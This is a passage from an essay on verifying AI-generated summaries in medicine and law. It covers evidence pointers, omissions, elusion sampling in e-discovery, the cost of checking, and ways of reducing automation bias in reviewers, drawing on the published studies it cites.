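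But the study does not isolate the effect of the citations. One group had recommendations with citations and the other had no AI, so good recommendations could have produced the whole gain. A third group with the same recommendations but no citations would have shown whether the citations contributed. The students also had more time than court staff do, so they may have opened more of the citations.

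Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) that did compare two kinds of AI help. The 206 law students in the study worked with legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Directing people to the right part of a document may therefore be more useful than replacing it with a summary. However, the result covers only speed and quality, not how often students caught AI errors.

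Medicine has no better test of whether showing the evidence improves judgement. Verma and colleagues gave eight physicians summaries that all had references, so the study could not compare them with summaries that had none. Some of the physicians stopped using the summaries altogether after noticing what seemed to be minor mistakes. References that expose small errors could likewise lead doctors to abandon a tool that is mostly right.

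A preliminary study in *CARE* (2026) looked at whether clinicians correct faulty summaries. Its software flags summary sentences that may be invented and source sentences that the summary may have left out. With the flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left the other 44%. But the study had only three clinicians, all co-authors, and the flags warned of possible errors rather than pointing to evidence.

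Research on other professions gives little reason to assume that expertise prevents overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When shown a wrong AI label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay people. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference to overreliance.

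The trial of 100 lawyers outlined earlier could test pointers directly if only half the lawyers had them. With 200 chances to catch an error in each group, it would estimate the difference between the groups to within about 10 percentage points at best. That would be ample to detect a 40-point gap like the one between passages and explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but the trial could easily miss a 10-point effect like that of source links in Kim's experiment.

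## Omissions, which no pointer can show

An evidence pointer links a statement to its source, so it cannot show what was left out. If Margaret Doyle's history omits her penicillin allergy, the doctor could check the source of every line, find each one accurate, and still prescribe a penicillin. Similarly, the Lindqvist report could give the price, notice period and liability cap correctly, with a working link for each, but omit Harrow's right to leave if Lindqvist changes owner.

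Software that checks AI output also has difficulty detecting omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, and had LLMs score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of the LLM judge scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to check.

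People may not share this weakness. In the study of AI-drafted patient messages by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. But doctors know from training what a reply to a patient should include, and they couldn't know from training that Doyle's record has an allergy letter from 2017. In the small clinician study in *CARE*, reviewers had the source text and were told to highlight important content missing from the summary. Without software flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions that an LLM had identified, and took 11.4 minutes per review.

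### How often summaries leave things out

Omissions were the main complaint when Kahl and colleagues asked ten emergency and primary care physicians in San Diego to try a chart-review tool built into their record system. The physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers who sorted the comments counted 46 reports of missing information and five of hallucinations or other errors. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly the old model's small context window. These counts aren't error rates because they include only what the physicians noticed.

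A study of breast cancer patients shows that summaries with good citations can still be incomplete. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, used GPT-4o to summarise scanned records from other hospitals and cite each source by file name and page number. Surgeons and physician assistants rated the summaries for 62 patients on a scale of 1 to 5.

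| Quality | Summaries rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Citations present and appropriate | 85% |
| Accurate | 84% |
| Useful | 81% |
| Succinct | 79% |
| Thorough, without omissions | 55% |

The other 45% scored 3 or less for thoroughness. Users reported errors in 25 of the 62 summaries (40%), and clinicians judged 13 of those serious enough to affect treatment. One summary put the cancer in the wrong breast. Another didn't mention that a biopsy clip (a marker left in the breast to show where a sample came from) had moved. Seventeen summaries had errors about imaging, and in 13 of these, information was missing.

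An earlier test of the same tool scored accuracy and completeness separately. For the 18 patients with an MRI scan, the summary of the scan was accurate in 83.3% of cases and complete in 44.4%. A reader who checked only what those summaries stated would have found little wrong with most of them.

Newer models still leave things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the narrative part of the discharge summary for 25 hospital stays. Their software picked out ten sentences per stay that a doctor would probably have covered but the AI had not. Two clinicians reviewed these sentences, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. The true number could be higher, since the clinicians saw only ten sentences per stay. It could also be lower, because only one clinician had to confirm an omission, and each sentence came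 with a short LLM-written account of its context that may have made it seem more important.

By contrast, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) reports that only 6.8% of AI summaries at a Dutch academic hospital received low scores for completeness. How readers were asked about omissions may explain much of the difference. Readers can easily overlook a gap when they score a whole summary, but may well agree that a particular missing sentence belonged there when they are shown it.

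Doctors' notes are incomplete too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of their two collections, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. Park and colleagues cite a primary care study in which AI summaries were less likely than clinicians' summaries to omit important information. Omissions are therefore a reason to keep the full record available, but a poor reason to prefer a colleague's summary over an AI summary.

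### Facts without reasons

A summary can also contain the right facts but leave out the reasons for them. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analysed 64 Reddit discussions, seven of them about AI in clinical documents and communication. In one, a rehabilitation clinician described an AI-written discharge summary that read well and listed the drugs a patient had started. It left out the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers and for the dose of an anti-seizure drug, and whether the patient had ever had a seizure. The medication record already showed what the patient had received, but the clinician needed to know why.

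The evidence for lost reasoning is thin because it comes mainly from that one discussion, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work or see the summary. Another contributor pointed out that an AI summary can be no better than the notes behind it, so the hospital's doctors may never have written their reasons down. A third had used LLMs for discharge summaries and found that they left out detail, but the contributor still saved time after adding it back.

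The problem is still plausible, and counting missing facts might not detect it. "Takes apixaban since February 2026" is true of Doyle, and a pointer to the cardiologist's letter would fully support it. But if the cardiologist changed the drug because warfarin had made her bleed, a doctor who reads only that line will not know that she is prone to bleeding.

### Statements that something is absent

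Sometimes a report states that something is absent, for example "The agreement has no change-of-control clause" (a clause that gives one side rights if the other changes owner). The lawyer then has a statement to question, but no single passage can confirm it. Confirming it would require reading the whole agreement and both amendments, although clause 14.2 alone would prove it false. A pointer to clause 14.1, which covers ordinary grounds for termination, could even mislead, because a lawyer who read only that clause would see nothing wrong.

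Negative statements are also often ambiguous. "No known drug allergies" might mean that a doctor asked Doyle and recorded her answer, that the tool searched all 412 notes and found nothing, or that the few passages it retrieved didn't mention allergies. Even a note that records her answer may be older than the 2017 letter. Park and colleagues found a real case in which a summary described the patient's axilla, the armpit area where doctors look for spread to the lymph nodes, as negative, although none of the studies had examined it. Other summaries listed finished reports as pending.

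A record of the search would be better evidence for a negative statement than a passage. For the Lindqvist agreement it might look like this:

| What the tool discloses | Example | What the lawyer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | The 2021 agreement and the first amendment | The second amendment is missing |
| Terms used | "Change of control", "change of ownership" | A clause could say "ceases to be a subsidiary" instead |
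| Pages it could not read | Pages 31 and 32, a poor scan | Someone has to read those pages |
| Closest passages found | Clause 18, on transferring the contract | Clause 18 might have a similar effect on a sale |

Such a record shows where the search was weak, but not whether the LLM interpreted the text correctly. For a 64-page contract, the tool could also answer the same question about every clause, with a link to each. The lawyer could then check a series of small statements and read the clauses most likely to matter. The full agreement should stay one click away, since in the experiment by Irons and colleagues the full text also helped people judge answers that combined several facts.

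With large collections, much of the search may happen before the AI reads anything. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn ran 25 search strings first and gave its LLM tool only the 204,444 documents that remained. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) calls this the layering problem, because a relevant document that contains none of the search terms never reaches the AI. A statement that the AI found no document on some subject would cover only the documents it received.

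### How lawyers estimate what they missed

After a legal discovery review, lawyers can measure omissions by reading a random sample of the documents that they or their software discarded, often called the null set. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate, which lawyers can use to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

Suppose a review finds 3,600 relevant documents and discards 100,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded ones and find 6 that are relevant.

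- **Elusion rate:** 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%
- **Estimated misses:** 0.4% × 100,000 = 400
- **Recall:** 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 400) = 90%

The estimate is less precise than it looks because it depends on six documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 150 to 870 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from about 81% to 96%. Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which lawyers sample 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones. That implies the review missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If it had found 3,600, its recall could be anywhere from 55% to 90%.

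Lawyers often choose a sample of about that size because it gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That margin is adequate for estimating a share near one half, but 5% of 100,000 discarded documents is 5,000, more than the estimated 4,000 relevant documents in the entire first example. The law firm Sidley reports that the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* argued over the confidence level and margin of error in 2024. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a 2-point margin, and the defendants wanted 95% with a 5-point margin. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' terms require a sample of about 3,400 documents and the defendants' about 385.

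The parties also disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion, and the choice matters when relevant documents are rare. In July 2026, the court in *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, entered an agreed protocol for AI review that allows an elusion rate of up to 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If only 2,000 of 100,000 documents were relevant, a review that found none of them would have an elusion rate of 2% and pass.

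The sample must also cover everything that the review left out. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that lawyers often sample only documents that no person has read, and so miss relevant ones that human reviewers wrongly rejected. If a review starts by filtering documents with search terms, the sample should also include documents without those terms. The people who read the sample can also make mistakes. If they recognise only two-thirds of the relevant documents, the six they found should have been about nine, and the estimate of 400 misses should be 600.

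Courts don't expect perfect recall. In a 2026 dispute with Uber, the Federal Trade Commission asked the court to raise the company's recall target from 75% to 85%, and the judge refused, as eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026) reports. A party may also have no right to see the other side's figures. The judge in *Schulte* declined to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates without evidence of a specific gap. Only the party that holds the discarded documents can measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains.

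Even an exact count of missed documents would not show how important they are. The 400 might all be copies of one newsletter, or they might include the email that would decide the case. Lawyers can read the six they found in the sample and be somewhat reassured if all six are trivial, but a sample of 1,500 from 100,000 has only a 1.5% chance of containing any particular document.

### Could sampling work for a patient's chart?

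That weakness matters more in medicine, where a single missed fact can decide the treatment. Suppose the tool drew on 40 of Doyle's 412 notes, and her doctor read a random 50 of the remaining 372. If the allergy letter is among the 372, the doctor has a 13% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the doctor would need to read 354 of them. Sampling unused notes would also miss anything the tool read but left out, such as the kidney transplant assessment in the study by Kahl and colleagues.

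Sampling is more useful to a hospital than to a doctor with one patient. If clinicians checked AI summaries for 300 patients with serious drug allergies and found the allergy in every one, the hospital could be 95% confident that the tool omits it for no more than about 1% of such patients. That would help the hospital decide whether to use the tool, but Doyle's doctor still wouldn't know whether her summary was an exception.

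*CARE* shows how hard it is to protect an individual patient with a limit that holds only on average. The researchers set its software to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. For the three collections with long, heavily condensed documents, it had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences to meet that target, and it still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents. However, the study counted omissions very broadly. In one collection of hospital records, it classed 61% of source sentences as omissions. Many of these would make no difference to a doctor, and a summary a tenth as long as the record has to leave most sentences out.

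When a single fact could decide a case, a fixed list of questions is a better safeguard than a random sample. Doyle's doctor could require the tool to cover allergies, blood thinners and kidney function in every history, with a pointer if it found something and a search record if it didn't. The doctor can also search the notes for "penicillin", or ask Doyle. The lawyer's list for any purchase would include change of ownership.

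Fox and colleagues found that a similar approach helped LLM judges. Judges that first listed the facts from a consultation and then looked for each one in the note still missed most notes with omissions, but they flagged 25% to 37% of them and wrongly flagged only 3% to 6% of complete notes. The best earlier judge that scored notes on a scale flagged 8% of notes with omissions and 7% of complete notes.

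A list written in advance also covers only what its author thought of, and what belongs on it depends on the decision. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some of the omissions they found occurred because the tool used one prompt for both emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things. Doyle's penicillin allergy limits what a doctor can give her for pneumonia but would hardly matter if she had come in with a sprained wrist.

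## When checking is worth its cost

Neither Margaret Doyle's doctor nor the Lindqvist buyer's lawyer can trace every statement back through the file, so each must choose which ones to check. A check pays for itself when

**p × d × L > c**

- **p** is the chance that the statement is wrong.
- **d** is the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one.
- **L** is the loss avoided by finding it.
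- **c** is the verification cost, the time and effort of the check in money.

Suppose a statement in the Lindqvist report has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would find 90% of errors, and an undetected error would cost $2,000. The check would save an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $36. If the lawyer's time costs $5 a minute, a 12-minute search of the file costs $60, which is more than the check would save. If the tool locates the relevant passage, a 30-second look costs only $2.50, so the check is worthwhile even though the tool is no more accurate.

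With these figures, the search is worth its cost only if more than one statement in 30 is wrong, and the quick look only if more than one in 720 is. But the two checks may not find the same errors. A quick look at the old note would confirm that Doyle takes warfarin, while a search might find the letter about apixaban. If the quick look found only 30% of errors, it would still be worth $12, but a statement that passed it would have a 1.4% chance of being wrong, not much below the original 2%.

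L is the expected loss from an error, no matter who bears it. The wrong liability cap costs the buyer $18 million only if a claim that large arises. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is $180,000 and the check is worth $3,240, enough to pay for almost eleven hours of reading.

### Whether people respond to the cost

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Across five experiments, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time.

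| What the researchers changed | Term in the formula | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| A larger maze, with only the AI's suggested exit | c rises | Higher |
| The AI's route highlighted on the maze | c falls | Lower in the largest mazes, no clear change in smaller ones |
| The route written out as "left, up, right" | c barely falls | Higher than with highlighting, about the same as with no route |
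| Pay per correct maze raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | L rises | Lower |

The result for smaller mazes may explain why so many trials of AI explanations have found no benefit. If solving a problem takes about as long as reading the explanation, the explanation saves no effort. By the same logic, a pointer into 412 notes is much more useful than one into a two-page letter, where it adds little.

The AI's mistakes were easier to see in the mazes than they are in medical records, because a wrong route always went through a wall and anyone who followed it would notice. Participants also got some idea of p by practising with feedback on right and wrong answers, which doctors and lawyers seldom get.

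Fok and Weld go further and argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. For example, a computer can take exponentially long to find a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but it can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

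Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear gain from the explanations. Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that highlighting a route to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because another exit might be nearer, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would let the user check the answer. The same problem arises with facts that may be outdated, such as "takes warfarin." One note that lists the drug cannot show that it is the patient's latest prescription, but a dated list of every note about blood thinners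 could. For statements about the present, a tool should therefore show competing passages as well as the best match.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that checking cancels out much of what lawyers gain from AI. With his shorter statement of the case in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), the argument runs:

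1. AI models reproduce patterns and have no built-in connection to the facts, so any output may be wrong.
2. Nobody can see how a model reached its answer, so its workings don't reveal which outputs are wrong.
3. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they must "exhaustively verify" AI output.
4. As AI saves more time, the need to verify grows with it, because mistakes cost more when people trust the tool more.
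5. The net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the verification cost, so it will often be negligible.

The first premise is true but doesn't show how often the output is wrong, and the error rates Yuvaraj cites come from outdated tests by Magesh and colleagues. The second premise matters less when the answer is in a document, because the lawyer can confirm it there.

The formula supports Yuvaraj's conclusion for citations in a court filing: a lawyer should check them, because looking up a case takes a minute or two and the penalties for citing a fake one are heavy. It doesn't support checking the spelling of a company's address in an internal report. A duty to be accurate doesn't by itself require the same effort on both.

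The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which in turn depends on the pointers. Suppose the Lindqvist report has 60 statements, and that reading the agreement and writing the report by hand would take six hours. If each statement links to the right clause, checking all 60 takes half an hour. Without links, each check takes 12 minutes and all 60 take 12 hours, twice as long as doing the work by hand. Yuvaraj is right about this report if the average check takes more than six minutes and wrong if it takes much less. If the lawyer also spends three hours reading the agreement for omissions, the saving with links falls from five and a half hours to two and a half.

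Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* defends the paradox with an example. An LLM does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations, and checking that each case exists and supports the point might take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case, which is plausible if the lawyer has to read the opinions. But a careful lawyer who found the same cases by hand would have read them too, and if checking takes eight hours, the AI still saves two.

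Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that Yuvaraj offers no timing data. A lawyer with more than three decades in practice replied in the comments that timing data isn't needed, because someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may take a long time to be sure. The commenter has a fair point about proving that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer who can't find it in the main legal databases can delete the citation without proving that. Reviewers can limit the time they spend checking a statement by discarding it, provided that it wouldn't matter if it were true. Doyle's doctor can leave the gallbladder operation unconfirmed, but could not safely ignore an allergy just because no source for it turned up.

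The few available time measurements are mixed. Law students given AI recommendations with citations were about a quarter faster in the default-judgment experiment, including the time they spent checking. The physicians given heart-failure summaries saved less than a minute per patient, a difference that could have been due to chance. The paradox is therefore a real risk for some tasks but a poor general rule. MIT Sloan reports that AI adoption has so far been concentrated in areas where people can check the output quickly, which is consistent with the formula.

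A more modest version of Yuvaraj's claim is easier to defend. Lawfare argues that how fast lawyers can understand contracts limits how much AI can speed up legal work without weakening oversight. If a job used to take six hours and checking takes half an hour, the job can become at most twelve times faster, even if AI produces the draft instantly.

### When errors become rare

As tools improve, each check saves less money. If only one statement in 1,000 is wrong, the check that was worth $36 is worth $1.80, and even the 30-second look costs more than it saves. That look would still be worth its cost for statements where a mistake costs $20,000.

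Reviewers also become less likely to find the errors that remain. The best evidence comes from people searching images. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by the same group found that much of the effect came from people needing stronger evidence before they reported a target, while their ability to tell a target from clutter changed less.

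Experts, too, are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer.

So d falls along with p in the formula, although fewer mistakes get through overall. The drop in d may be smaller when checking a located passage than when searching an image, because the reader compares two figures and doesn't have to decide when to stop looking. No trial with medical or legal summaries seems to have tested this.

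Selective checking can restore some of the value if reviewers know where errors are likely. Suppose two of 100 statements are wrong, and reviewers use a warning sign to flag ten statements that contain, on average, 80% of the errors. Each flagged statement has a 16% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth $288. The 12-minute search, which wasn't worth its cost for any statement when all 100 looked alike, is now worth it for these ten. Checking each of the other 90 is worth about $8, enough for a quick look but not for a search.

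A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and reports a "High-Confidence Error Rate" that peaked at 31.7%. The models gave confident and mostly sound answers on established contract principles but failed on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, so the subject of the question was a better guide to risk than the stated confidence. This fits the argument in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) that legal hallucinations are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than random glitches. A lawyer could reasonably check the amended terms of the Lindqvist agreement more closely than the rest, and Doyle's doctor could do the same for her current drugs.

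The first of those papers also reports a survey of 380 law students, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified more often. Self-reports can't show that the experience changed their habits, but if it did, fewer people will learn to check this way as tools improve, because fewer will encounter fabricated citations.

Reviewers usually know how much harm an error would do (L) better than how likely it is (p). A lawyer can't tell from the report whether the liability cap is wrong, but knows that a mistake there would be serious. When reviewers can check only some statements and have no reliable warning sign, it makes sense to start with the ones where an error would do the most harm. A firm should still check some ordinary statements at random, even where a single check isn't justified on its own, because otherwise it couldn't notice if p rose after a software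 update.

### When review makes a better system worse

The formula assumes that a check can only help. A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If **f** is the chance of that, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review raises accuracy only when

**p × d > (1 − p) × f**

Here d must cover both finding the error and replacing it with the right answer. Suppose an AI is wrong in 17% of cases and a doctor corrects half of its mistakes, which raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Overruling slightly more than 10% of the AI's right answers would cancel that gain. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases and the doctor still corrects half of its mistakes, overruling slightly more than 1% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

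The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors apply this kind of reasoning to medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people with AI improved results when people alone were better than AI alone, and lowered them when AI alone was better. They suggest that one cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, which would raise f. They also suggest that doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI,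 which would lower d.

The trial by Goh and colleagues was an early sign of the problem, since physicians who could use GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. But the model's lead over physicians without it is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The trial also let doctors consult GPT-4 rather than asking them to review its finished answers, which is a different task.

The difference between AI and doctors has since widened. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system that can ask for more information about a case and order tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* gives these scores:

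| Cases | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compared the AI with individual physicians but did not test what happens when a physician reviews the AI's diagnoses. The outcome of that review would depend on whether the physician could recognise the 17% that were wrong, which is the point Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise about differing mistakes.

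Critics of the essay mostly give reasons to keep doctors involved in care rather than evidence that doctors improve an AI's diagnoses. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points out that doing better on measurable tasks need not improve patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. The head of the American Medical Association, quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), doubts that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical AI companies, which is a reason to read its forecasts sceptically, but its argument about review is sound when reviewers can check the AI only against their own, less accurate judgement.

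Checking a file is different because the reviewer has the source. A doctor who sees "35%" in the scan report can correct "ejection fraction 55%" without being a better diagnostician than the AI. Fok and Weld work out what this is worth when verification is perfect. If the AI is right with probability a, and the person would be right with probability h on the cases it gets wrong, together they are right with probability

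**a + (1 − a) × h**

In their example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, because the person keeps its right answers and redoes the rest. A lawyer who is right 90% of the time would reach 99.8% with a tool that is right 98% of the time. The combined accuracy can never be lower than the AI's own.

Checks are imperfect, and when errors are rare, most of the statements that reviewers reject will be right, as the rates from Irons and colleagues' experiment implied. Review would do serious damage if every rejection replaced a true statement with a false one, but reviewers can consult the source document first. For example, a lawyer who doubts the liability cap can reread clause 9 before changing the figure. A reviewer who alters a statement only after finding a passage that contradicts it will keep f close to zero.

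That rule doesn't cover every line of a summary. "Low risk of bleeding" is a judgement that a doctor can't verify against any single note, so reviewing it is more like the task physicians faced in the diagnosis studies. A more accurate diagnostic system doesn't remove the need to check the file. If the history it receives wrongly lists warfarin and omits the penicillin allergy, it will base its reasoning on two errors that affect Doyle's treatment.

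## Warnings, training, prompts and automatic checkers

A hospital or law firm can also try to change how its reviewers approach AI output. Warnings and training are meant to make reviewers more cautious about everything the AI produces. Some systems ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Others draw attention to particular statements, with a coloured signal beside each one or with software that checks it against the record. General caution mostly makes reviewers accept fewer statements, whether right or wrong, whereas a signal that tends to differ between the two can help reviewers tell right statements from wrong ones.

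### Warnings and training

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that students who were warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and checking remained uncommon. Some students said they already trusted AI at mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to resemble real deadlines.

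A warning may therefore work best when it names a task that people have no firm opinion about. "This tool often misses recent drug changes" would probably make Margaret Doyle's doctor more likely to check her current drugs than "AI can make mistakes" would. But the result is about how often students checked, not how many errors they caught, and an emergency doctor is under at least as much time pressure as the students were.

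*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A general warning reduced trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on readers' reasoning. Correcting the article's false claims did reduce its influence, but in document review someone must first find the errors.

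Short lessons have done no better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then worked on math puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, half of which was wrong, and followed the wrong advice 52.1% of the time. Longer training does not always prevent overreliance either, since the physicians misled in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of it.

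Feedback is more promising. In an experiment at the Wharton School, which Scientific American also describes, item-by-item feedback and cash for correct answers both reduced deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it. An employer could provide such feedback using practice files with known errors.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements and think again. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, reduce overreliance on AI. They asked 199 people online to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

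Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing methods, participants had to either decide before seeing the suggestion, with the option to change their answer afterward, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
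| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing methods reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Total accuracy barely changed because people with the forcing methods did worse when the AI was right. Calculated roughly from the averages, their accuracy on the questions the AI got right was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. By the same calculation, forcing made people a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more cautious about accepting suggestions (c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2).

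The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait. Participants tended to like and trust the system less when they did better when its suggestions were wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 people, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

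In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

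Everett and colleagues planted no AI errors, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. Under those conditions, a method that makes doctors follow the AI less will tend to lower their scores, so the result doesn't rule out that deciding first could protect them from wrong advice. However, physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) who diagnosed first sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

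The trial also found that GPT-4 often repeated doctors' own diagnoses, which they could easily mistake for a second opinion. Doctors who reached their answers before using the AI pasted them into the chat, and GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% of cases in which it had not been given a doctor's answer.

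In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used 61 published cases to test how a clinician's input affected 21 versions of eight models. When the prompt included a clinician's list of diagnoses that lacked the right one, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Newer models may resist this influence better, but a doctor who wants an independent opinion can leave their own answer out of the prompt.

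In document review, people can decide only a few things for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Doyle's doctor could ask her about allergies before opening the history. The lawyer could read clause 9 of the Lindqvist agreement before the report. This takes no longer than reading it afterwards, and the lawyer wouldn't be expecting to see $20 million.

### A traffic light beside each answer

The 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues that differed from answer to answer. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design partly repeated that of the first trial, but this time both groups received the same mixture of sound and faulty recommendations.

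The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- **Red:** below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
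- **Orange:** above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** 100%, which requires full confidence from all three models.

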